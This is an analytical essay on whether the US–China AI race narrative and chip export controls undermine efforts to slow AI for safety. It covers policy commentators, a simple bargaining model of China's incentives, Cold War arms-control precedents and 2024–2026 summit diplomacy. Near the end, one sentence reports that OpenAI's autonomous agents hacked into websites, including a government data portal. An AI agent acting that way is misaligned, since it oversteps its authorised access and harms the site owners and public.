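There is plenty of evidence that politicians use the race with China to argue against slowing AI down for safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Vice President Vance's worry that if America paused to focus on safety, we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth had considered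 the alignment problem and judged China the greater risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a New York Times report that in September 2026, after Amodei published his plan for slowing down, Trump said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. The paper also quotes Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

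The race argument does not always prevail. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters called necessary to beat China, but Congress never enacted it. California adopted SB 53, which makes the largest developers disclose their safety policies. That is a light rule, though, while a pause would require companies to slow development.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such rejections the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Abiri argues that this view depends on three assumptions, and he disputes them all. The first is that a lead won by deregulating would last, but he cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models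 shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow companies down a lot. He thinks good rules often speed innovation up, though most of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. The third is that racing makes a country safer, but he argues that the same deregulation would help its enemies get tools for propaganda and biological weapons.

His point about lasting leads also counts against the lead strategy. If Chinese models catch up within months, America can't slow down much for safety without losing its lead. A supporter could reply that the gap in chips matters more than the gap in test scores.

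It is less clear that safety advocates are advancing the argument. In May 2025, when the Trump administration was scrapping a Biden rule on chip exports, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) complained in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that the government was "determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning the AI race." He said he disagreed with putting the race ahead of human survival, but thought that people who did so should at least "try and actually win it".

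Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in a comment that this was a surprisingly common mistake in the AI safety community. He wrote that people who think in abstractions can see a situation sliding towards a bad equilibrium and feel almost offended when somebody doesn't move towards it. He compared this to his own urge to tell shopkeepers who undercharge that they don't understand economics, even though their customers are better off. He also gave Aschenbrenner's essays as an example. He ended with an old joke about an engineer who lies under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners what is wrong with it.

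A reader called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz on the grounds that he was showing people who already wanted to win that winning required chip controls, a policy he favoured for other reasons. That defence is fair for readers who had made up their minds, but weaker for undecided readers, who see someone prominent for his worries about AI helping one side of a race he thinks nobody should run. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, welcomed American blunders that only slowed America down. He granted that keeping chips in Western hands might make a later ban on AGI easier to enforce, but said he would give that up for a few more years.

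### Cheap rules and expensive chips

Alexander thinks safety rules mostly don't conflict with beating China, because they cost so little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills ask the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. He estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, or 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the true cost to about 1% of training. He adds another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce America's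 computing advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

Chip sales affect America's lead over China far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued. Selling China the advanced chips then under discussion would cut the ratio to about two. Yet Sacks opposed safety rules and also worked to loosen the export controls. Alexander concludes that people like Sacks are telling a story about government and regulation rather than analysing the race with China.

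He even thinks safety rules might increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft, including by Chinese spies. Location tags on chips would hinder smugglers. A small rule that prevented an accident might also prevent a panicked crackdown on the industry, like the one on aviation after 11 September 2001. He concedes that some regulation could hurt. Colorado's AI Act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. This could slow adoption, and China hopes to win by putting AI to practical use faster than America does.

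Alexander's answer is a good one for a politician who sincerely wants to win and has not worked out how much safety rules would reduce the lead. It is less useful against the interference argument, because by his own account many opponents of safety rules are not weighing effects on the lead at all. If they ignore chip sales, which reduce the lead far more, shrinking a rule's effect on the lead will not win them over. His answer also works better for disclosure than for a halt. America would keep its lead under a pause that also bound China, but a politician who believes in the race will doubt that China would ever agree to one.

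Alexander also says that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", which is close to what worries Ngo. Alexander has himself doubted the race framework. His earlier Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the winner of the electricity race did not end up ruling the world. He says in a footnote to the later post that he is accepting the framework for the sake of argument.

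In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. He thinks the 1% figure measures the wrong thing. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but in his view they slow the company by much more than their 2.5% share of the staff. Rules also accumulate, as they did for banks after 2008. Alexander's argument also relies on China's leaders not believing in superintelligence. Krishnan calls this assumption unstable because the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek does believe in it and the Communist Party can redirect money very quickly.

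Krishnan's evidence is weak too. His Facebook example consists of a headcount and an impression, and he concedes that most proposed rules do not yet seem to do much damage. He had a chatbot assign probabilities to 1,024 combinations of assumptions about AI, but does not claim that the results are accurate. He also suspects that young star researchers will avoid labs with a lot of compliance work. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon replied that most compliance work on frontier models is close to applied research, which people are generally happy to do. Krishnan's point still stands that the damage a rule does depends on how close the race is and whether AI can improve itself. If the race is close and AI can improve itself, "every month matters", and 1% is no longer obviously trivial.

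Neither writer accounts for the safety measure that would cause the most delay, which is stopping at a dangerous moment to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner argued for a lead because America could "cash in" part of it for this purpose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. If Washington treats every delay as helping China, it won't use its lead this way, however large the lead is. The argument for beating China would then have weakened the safety case for seeking a lead, along with everyone else's case for safety.

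### Would the argument have won without safety advocates?

Companies were citing the race with China to oppose regulation before most politicians had heard of AI safety. Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony concerned facial recognition and competition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found that industry and national security figures also cited the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules, which have little to do with extinction. Politicians also became alarmed without prompting from safety researchers. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies a broader "AI nationalism" in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings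 on AI oversight, where Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's.

Safety advocates did help spread one version of the claim, that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good. That version was influential under Biden, and in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. But Altman had used a similar story to ask for money in 2017, and Trump's officials have kept racing even though they doubt that AGI is near. The case for beating China would very probably have dominated without the advocates' help.

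The case for beating China is more likely to hurt safety rules by limiting what their advocates can say. Someone who has told a senator that China must not win the AI race will find it awkward to add that a few months' delay doesn't matter. But advocates who are hawkish on China may get a hearing from politicians who would never meet a protest group. Alexander mentions a Washington Examiner article that held "effective altruists" responsible for some of the strongest bills to protect America's lead. It is unknown whether any of that goodwill has carried over to safety rules.

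### Can talk of a race start one?

All this assumes there is a race with China. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued, in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, a rule that bound all of them would slow that race and help China less than politicians suppose.

Transformer gives some evidence for this view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. Published plans could leave out a secret project. The stronger evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Liu thinks any serious state attempt at AGI would require.

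Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they doubt that America has raced consistently either, because it has often loosened its chip controls. They fear that American talk could change this. If Beijing came to believe that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, it might feel compelled to race. Each side's precautions would then look like aggression to the other. They think the resulting race could end in American defeat, war, or both countries losing control of the technology.

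Concern about the race narrative is almost as old as the narrative itself. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology, announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), gave a similar warning. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their view that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. This is plausible, but none of these writers points to a Chinese decision that American rhetoric caused. Beijing might respond far more to what Washington does, including its chip controls, than to what it says.

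There is one small sign that the rhetoric also makes it harder to argue for safety inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. Alexander expects that American safety rules would, conversely, help cautious people in China. Neither country would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues think the United States should share what it learns about alignment even without an agreement, as it once told the Soviet Union about the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

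## Do chip controls give leverage for a treaty or destroy trust?

Chip controls are the main tool of the lead strategy, and no treaty to slow AI would mean much without China. Supporters of the lead strategy often say that controls help bring about a treaty, because China will negotiate seriously only if it expects to lose the race. Critics answer that every new restriction makes Chinese leaders less inclined to believe an American promise. If both are right, controls make a treaty more attractive to China but also less credible, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

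People on both sides debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, after the Trump administration relaxed its controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Ales Ziegler thought the change was probably good for humanity and asked what he was missing. One person who replied works on export control policy.

### Making the race look worse

The specialist argued that a state will stop racing only if it expects to do worse in the race than under a deal, and that chip controls lower China's expectations of the race. If the United States sold China as many chips as it wanted and then proposed a mutual pause, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to accept. The specialist pointed out that countries give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not beforehand.

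The specialist also thought the controls had already damaged US relations with China. China would not forgive the original rules, or the tighter ones of 2023 and 2024, just because Washington relaxed them, so easing the controls would give up an advantage without regaining trust.

Some American hawks agree that China's weakness is one reason it is interested in talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that works mainly on nuclear strategy, argues that Beijing wants international arms control for AI partly because it knows it is behind, especially in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other products.

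The claim that the controls have already done their damage to trust is the weakest part of the case. Companies keep finding ways around the controls, so Washington has to keep updating them, and each update can cause a new quarrel. When the Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad, China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rules ran counter to understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Protesting takes little effort, but officials who had given up on American promises would have little reason to mention those understandings.

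### Making promises harder to believe

Ziegler accepted that controls could be useful leverage if China were trying to build superintelligence and the United States were trying to force it into a mutual pause, but he does not think this is the actual situation. He wrote that the Biden administration did not intend to agree to a pause when it imposed the controls, and that the Trump administration intends it even less. Chinese leaders therefore have little reason to see the controls as a bargaining move, and can more easily see them as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

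Ziegler's other premise is that a deal requires both leverage and trust. A country that stops racing while its rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if it had never signed, so each side has to believe the other will keep its word. Ziegler thinks the United States already has plenty of leverage over China because it is so powerful, but that the two countries lack trust. If he is right, a policy that adds leverage but reduces trust makes a deal less likely.

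Ziegler also rejected the idea that easing the controls would win back no trust. When Trump partly reversed his "Liberation Day" tariffs, asset prices partly recovered, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. Ziegler suggested a general rule that never harming someone's trust is better than stopping the harm, which is better than continuing it. He also noted that Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

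The Korean example shows that trust can return, but it took half a century. The tariff comparison is more recent, but prices recovered because investors bet that the tariffs would stay off, as Ziegler himself says. Chinese officials have watched Washington tighten, loosen and then tighten its chip rules again, so they may learn very little about the next few years from one relaxation.

The two also disagreed about how hostile chip controls are. The specialist compared them to American limits on selling F-35 fighters or nuclear technology, which many friendly countries accept. Ziegler thinks chips are more like steel or oil, which civilians need as well as armies, and governments usually treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. Chips do have far more civilian uses than fighters, but the oil comparison fits a ban on all chips better than a ban on only the most advanced ones, since a country can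 run most of its economy on ordinary processors.

Ziegler would prefer that the United States first offer China an international framework, and impose controls only if China refuses, giving the refusal as its reason. He compares this to the sanctions on Russia, which Western governments tied to the invasion of Ukraine. If Washington will not make such an offer, he would wait and prepare the ground. Another forum member objected that a president might be able to try one plan and then the other, but ordinary advocates cannot choose the order. They have to decide whether to support controls now, without knowing whether anyone will ever make the offer, and controls look valuable if nobody does. Ziegler agreed that controls help if the main hope is a secure American lead, but he worries that they might "poison the well" for later talks.

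### A model of China's choice

The disagreement is partly about size, and a small model makes that clearer. Suppose China is considering an agreement to stop racing. Let H be the value to China of a deal that both sides keep, R the value of continuing to race, and q the probability, in China's judgement, that the deal will hold. A broken deal is worth nothing. China accepts if:

q × H ≥ R

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that H is 60, R is 50 and q is 0.9. Signing is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to China, more than the 50 it gets from racing, so it accepts. Now suppose chip controls lower R to 40 but also make China less trusting.

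| Situation | q | Value of signing | Value of racing | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.9 | 54 | 50 | Accepts |
| Controls, moderate loss of trust | 0.75 | 45 | 40 | Accepts |
| Controls, severe loss of trust | 0.6 | 36 | 40 | Refuses |
| Controls imposed, then lifted, with trust partly restored | 0.75 | 45 | 50 | Refuses |

With these numbers, each 0.1 drop in trust lowers the value of signing by 6 points, and the controls lower the value of racing by 10 points. So the controls make signing more attractive relative to racing only if they reduce trust by less than about 0.17.

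In this example, China would have signed without controls, so controls could only do harm. They are useful when trust starts too low for a deal. If q starts at 0.8, signing is worth 48, which is less than R, and China refuses. If controls then cut R to 40 and q to 0.7, signing is worth 42, which is more than R, and China accepts. Controls lower the trust needed for a deal from 0.83 to 0.67.

The last row of the table is a problem for Ziegler. Suppose he is right that the controls did serious damage and that lifting them would repair half of it. China still refuses, because lifting them also makes racing more attractive again. Even if the United States should never have imposed the controls, that alone does not mean it should remove them now.

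Washington could instead keep the controls and promise to lift them as part of a deal. That raises H, since China would then get chips as well as safety if the deal is kept. If H rises from 60 to 70, signing is worth 42 even when q is only 0.6, and China accepts. But H rises only if China expects that signing will end the controls. If China expects them to stay in place whatever it signs, they only make racing look worse.

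Verification also helps. The model assumed that a broken deal is worth nothing to China, but if inspectors caught American cheating early, China could start racing again before it had lost much. Suppose a broken deal is worth 20 in that case. With q at 0.6 and the original H of 60, signing is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44, which is more than the 40 from racing. Better inspection therefore makes a deal possible at a level of trust that would otherwise be too low.

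The United States also has to accept the deal, and controls can make it less willing to sign. Suppose Washington also values a kept deal at 60 and gives it a 0.8 chance of holding, so that signing is worth 48. If racing without controls is worth 45 to the United States, it signs. If controls raise that value to 50, it refuses. A larger lead gives the United States more to give up, so the same controls that persuade China to sign can lead the United States to refuse. Washington may also put the chance of the deal holding well below 0.8. The National Institute for Public Policy expects Beijing to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored the rules.

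### How much do controls hurt China's prospects?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly get them into China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can also improve models with more efficient algorithms, and DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite having less computing power. Countries benefit from AI by using it across the economy, which often takes only small models.

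American government tests show a small gap between Chinese and American models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. These figures suggest that Chinese leaders have little reason to see the race as lost, though they do not show how large the gap would have been without chip controls.

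But the controls have not yet had their full effect, because China can get around them. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Washington closed both routes and China found no substitute, China would lose almost 40% of that computing power. Enforcement could therefore still lower R a good deal, although China could respond by making more of its own chips.

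Chatham House is mainly concerned with whether chip controls can preserve America's lead. Negotiators need less than that, because controls are useful to them if they worsen China's prospects while the talks are going on. If Chatham House is right that companies will get round any single point of control, leverage from chips will shrink every year, and supporters should want to trade it soon rather than wait for a better moment, as the specialist on the forum seemed content to do.

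The United States is also vulnerable. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, and that Beijing has export controls of its own. If the American controls become too expensive for American companies, Washington may relax them before it gets anything in return, so Chinese leaders can decide to wait.

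### What would China want from a deal?

H is harder to estimate, since no one has offered China a treaty to slow AI. The available evidence is about how Chinese officials and commentators view the idea. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes that the state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as a "self-serving bid for profit."

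If Schaefer is right, the terms of a treaty matter more than the pressure behind it. A freeze that left China six months behind would be worth much less to China than an equal ceiling for both countries. Under an equal ceiling, the United States would have to stand still while China caught up, or give up capabilities it already had. Strong supporters of the lead strategy would oppose either.

China's leaders are also sceptical of arms control in general. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* traces this partly to a belief that negotiations weakened the Soviet Union, and partly to the fact that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet nuclear negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but nine months after it, in 1963, the two countries had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial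 ban on nuclear tests. The crisis made an honoured deal more valuable to both sides by showing them what could happen without one. An alarming AI accident could do the same, but Schaefer thinks China's conduct during COVID suggests that after a serious incident it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

### Are chip controls "AI safety"?

China's trust in an agreement, q, also depends on whether its officials and researchers believe Americans mean what they say about safety. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab warned in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China would leave the world less able to withstand shared threats. In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, she objected to the way many Americans in the field describe chip controls.

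*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply on the newsletter Silicon Ranch, summarizes Qian's argument and disputes it. Qian described American researchers telling Chinese people about their work on export controls, or asking for help with it, as if everyone concerned about AI would approve. She thinks that calling the controls "safety" makes Chinese colleagues less willing to engage on other safety questions. She used the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

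The reply comes from someone who works on export controls and agrees that the researchers were foolish, but thinks they made a different mistake. The researchers reasoned that everybody wants to reduce existential risk, that the spread of powerful AI increases it, and that chip controls limit the spread, so everybody should support chip controls. This leaves out who keeps the technology. People in Beijing and Washington might agree that few countries should have the most dangerous AI and still disagree about which ones. The writer concludes that controls are a safety measure, but a political one with winners and losers, and that nobody should expect the losers to help.

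That answers the charge of bad manners better than the worry about trust. If Chinese researchers learn that "AI safety" can mean a policy designed to hold their country back, they may see the next proposal, for joint testing or a pause, as another attempt to do so. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar complaint during a dispute over distillation (training one model on another's outputs), worrying in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* about security narratives becoming "tools of exclusion".

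The Silicon Ranch reply argues that different people can do the two jobs. The government and RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia talk to Chinese counterparts. The writer says that some engagement, for example on companies' safety frameworks, has succeeded while the controls were in force, but gives no details. The two sides are also not fully separate, because RAND has received money from the safety-minded Open Philanthropy, and a suspicious official in Beijing could easily find that out.

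Some evidence suggests that the damage to trust is limited. Amodei is among the best-known advocates of chip controls against China, yet when he published an essay on AI risk in January 2026, the influential Chinese account AI Era summarised it earnestly and called him "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). AI Era is a media account with no role in treaty negotiations, though. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, is closer to the government. It describes AI safety as one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible, although other channels of trust have weakened. The presidents also met in Shenzhen days after the November curbs and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But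 an agreement to stop training frontier models would require far more trust than these talks do.

In the reply, the writer concedes that they see no clear safety reason to stop China developing frontier models now, because current models seem well short of dangerous. They think the attempt hampers engagement for no good purpose. They propose banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power in the cloud, where providers can watch for dangerous uses, and admit that China might find this condescending. In November 2026 the United States did nearly the opposite and tightened the rules on renting. In June it had also acted as though some models were already dangerous when, according to The National Law Review, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its newest models.

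China has started to make the same argument about its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of its most advanced AI, and a spokesperson said the aim was to ensure "safety and controllability" and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Qian might take this as proof that governments describe any policy that suits them as a safety measure. The proposal also supports the reply's point that both governments see a safety case for controls but differ over who should control access to the technology.

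### Missiles built to be traded

The best Cold War evidence that bargaining chips give leverage is the history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 1979 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe with three nuclear warheads. That December, NATO ministers decided that the United States would place 572 new missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, and would meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The talks opened in 1981 but produced no agreement, and the Soviet delegation walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. Negotiators returned in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty, which eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side checked that the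 other had complied.

The United States had deployed weapons and then traded them away, and supporters of chip controls hope to do the same with the controls. But NATO had announced an offer together with the threat, as Ziegler wants, and gave the Soviet Union four years to avoid the deployment. American chip controls came with no such offer.

Even with an offer, the pressure nearly ended the negotiations. Soviet leaders feared that the new missiles could destroy their command posts within minutes, and relations in 1983 were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the model's terms, R fell and q fell with it. Trust recovered after Gorbachev took power in 1985, and historians still argue about how much the missiles influenced his decision to sign. The process took eight years, and there may be less time than that to negotiate a treaty on AI.

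NATO was also behind in this class of missile and threatened to catch up, whereas the United States is ahead in chips and is trying to stop China from catching up. On a strict reading of the analogy, China's progress would push Washington towards a treaty.

Missiles with multiple warheads, which can strike several targets, are the standard example of a bargaining chip that nobody traded. The United States first tested one in 1968. Talks on limiting long-range weapons began the next year, and defenders of the programme argued that it would strengthen the American position. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. Washington insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow wanted to allow testing, which only the Americans had done so far. The United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles that year, and the 1972 agreement did not limit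 them. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

Yet the same negotiations produced a successful trade. Nixon had won Senate approval for a missile defence system only after the vice president broke a tie. In 1972 both countries agreed to strict limits on such defences. Many American politicians had never wanted the system, so it was easy to give up. By contrast, the armed forces wanted multiple warheads for their own sake and believed they were ahead.

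Those who want a lasting American lead would not want to trade chip controls for a treaty that let China catch up, just as the armed forces did not want to trade their warheads. But Nvidia has long wanted to sell to China, and some of Trump's advisers agree with it, so the United States may give the controls away too easily. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in broader trade negotiations. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that in June 2025 Washington agreed to lift new controls and allow licensed exports of Nvidia's H20 chips, while China agreed to license exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China was willing to make concessions for chips, but the United States had asked for minerals rather than an AI treaty.

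## What happened when chip controls and US–China talks ran together?

The United States has eased chip controls in exchange for minerals, but it has not offered to do so in exchange for limits on AI. The United States and China have still discussed AI safety on and off since 2024, while Washington kept changing its chip rules. If controls destroyed the trust needed for talks, each new restriction should have stalled the talks or left them without substance. China should have made a concession it would otherwise have refused if the controls gave the United States leverage.

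### The first controls and the Geneva meeting

The Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department rewrote the limits to cover those too. A month later, despite the new restrictions, Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in California and agreed to open government talks on AI.

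The chip controls probably changed what Chinese officials wanted to discuss. When American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, also describe a mismatch between the delegations, which pulled the meeting towards politics and trade. In its own account of the meeting, China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

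Geneva is the clearest case of chip controls getting in the way of a conversation about safety, but it is less clear that the conversation would have gone well without them. Singer thinks only the American side took extreme risks seriously at the time. As a sign that this has changed, he cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks, whose results Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called similar to his company's. If the Chinese government doubted the risks in 2024, it might have sent diplomats to Geneva even without the controls.

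### A promise that cost nothing

In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Two years of chip controls did not prevent this kind of promise, but there was little reason to expect that they would, since neither side's restraint depended on the other's and so neither had to trust the other.

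The United States widened the controls again in December 2024. China responded that month by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation. China did not retract the nuclear statement.

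China does not always keep talks separate from other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The Geneva dialogue on AI also had no second round before Biden left office, which may be because of the dispute over chip controls or simply because of the American election.

### Minerals, Mythos and the Beijing summit

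China restricted mineral exports again during the 2025 trade war, starting with seven rare earths in April and widening the restrictions in October. In late October, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, and China suspended its new controls for a year. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists a delay to a new export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies among the American concessions. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a partly unwritten bargain has sustained the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps its minerals flowing.

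On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks on AI safety. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices for keeping such models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

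In the six months before the summit, the United States eased its controls on some AI chips, including the H200, and on trade in mid-range chips and equipment, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, however. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Mythos had also given both governments a reason to talk whatever happened to chips. Both facts weaken any argument that easing controls produces goodwill and then talks.

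The negotiators in Beijing created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which left advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

### From the June order to the September agreement

Both governments added restrictions despite the goodwill. Within three weeks of the summit, the Commerce Department was closing what it called loopholes in its chip rules, and a Chinese spokesperson accused it of abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). On 12 June the US government went beyond chips and ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and the newly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from public use.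 The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

The order made it harder for the US to offer China one possible concession, access to American models for defence. Anthropic had given 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so they could repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and Amodei had refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that Chinese institutions could use American models for defence, but they want the subject kept off the agenda because Washington now finds it "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from the industry analyst Paul Triolo.

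In August, China's Commerce Ministry barred dealings with seven American companies and organisations and tightened controls on drones bound for the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) describes the measures, which came a month before Xi was due in Washington, as a response to a series of American restrictions.

Talks on AI went ahead despite the chip controls. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their regular trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit in Washington a few days later, the presidents agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

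The channel addresses a real problem. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar accident was not a deliberate attack.

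The governments left most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The two sides also published different names for the dialogue. The White House said that both would now use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI", according to the comparison of the two texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

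### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the next summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Six days later, as Trump set off for Asia, the administration announced its new chip rule.

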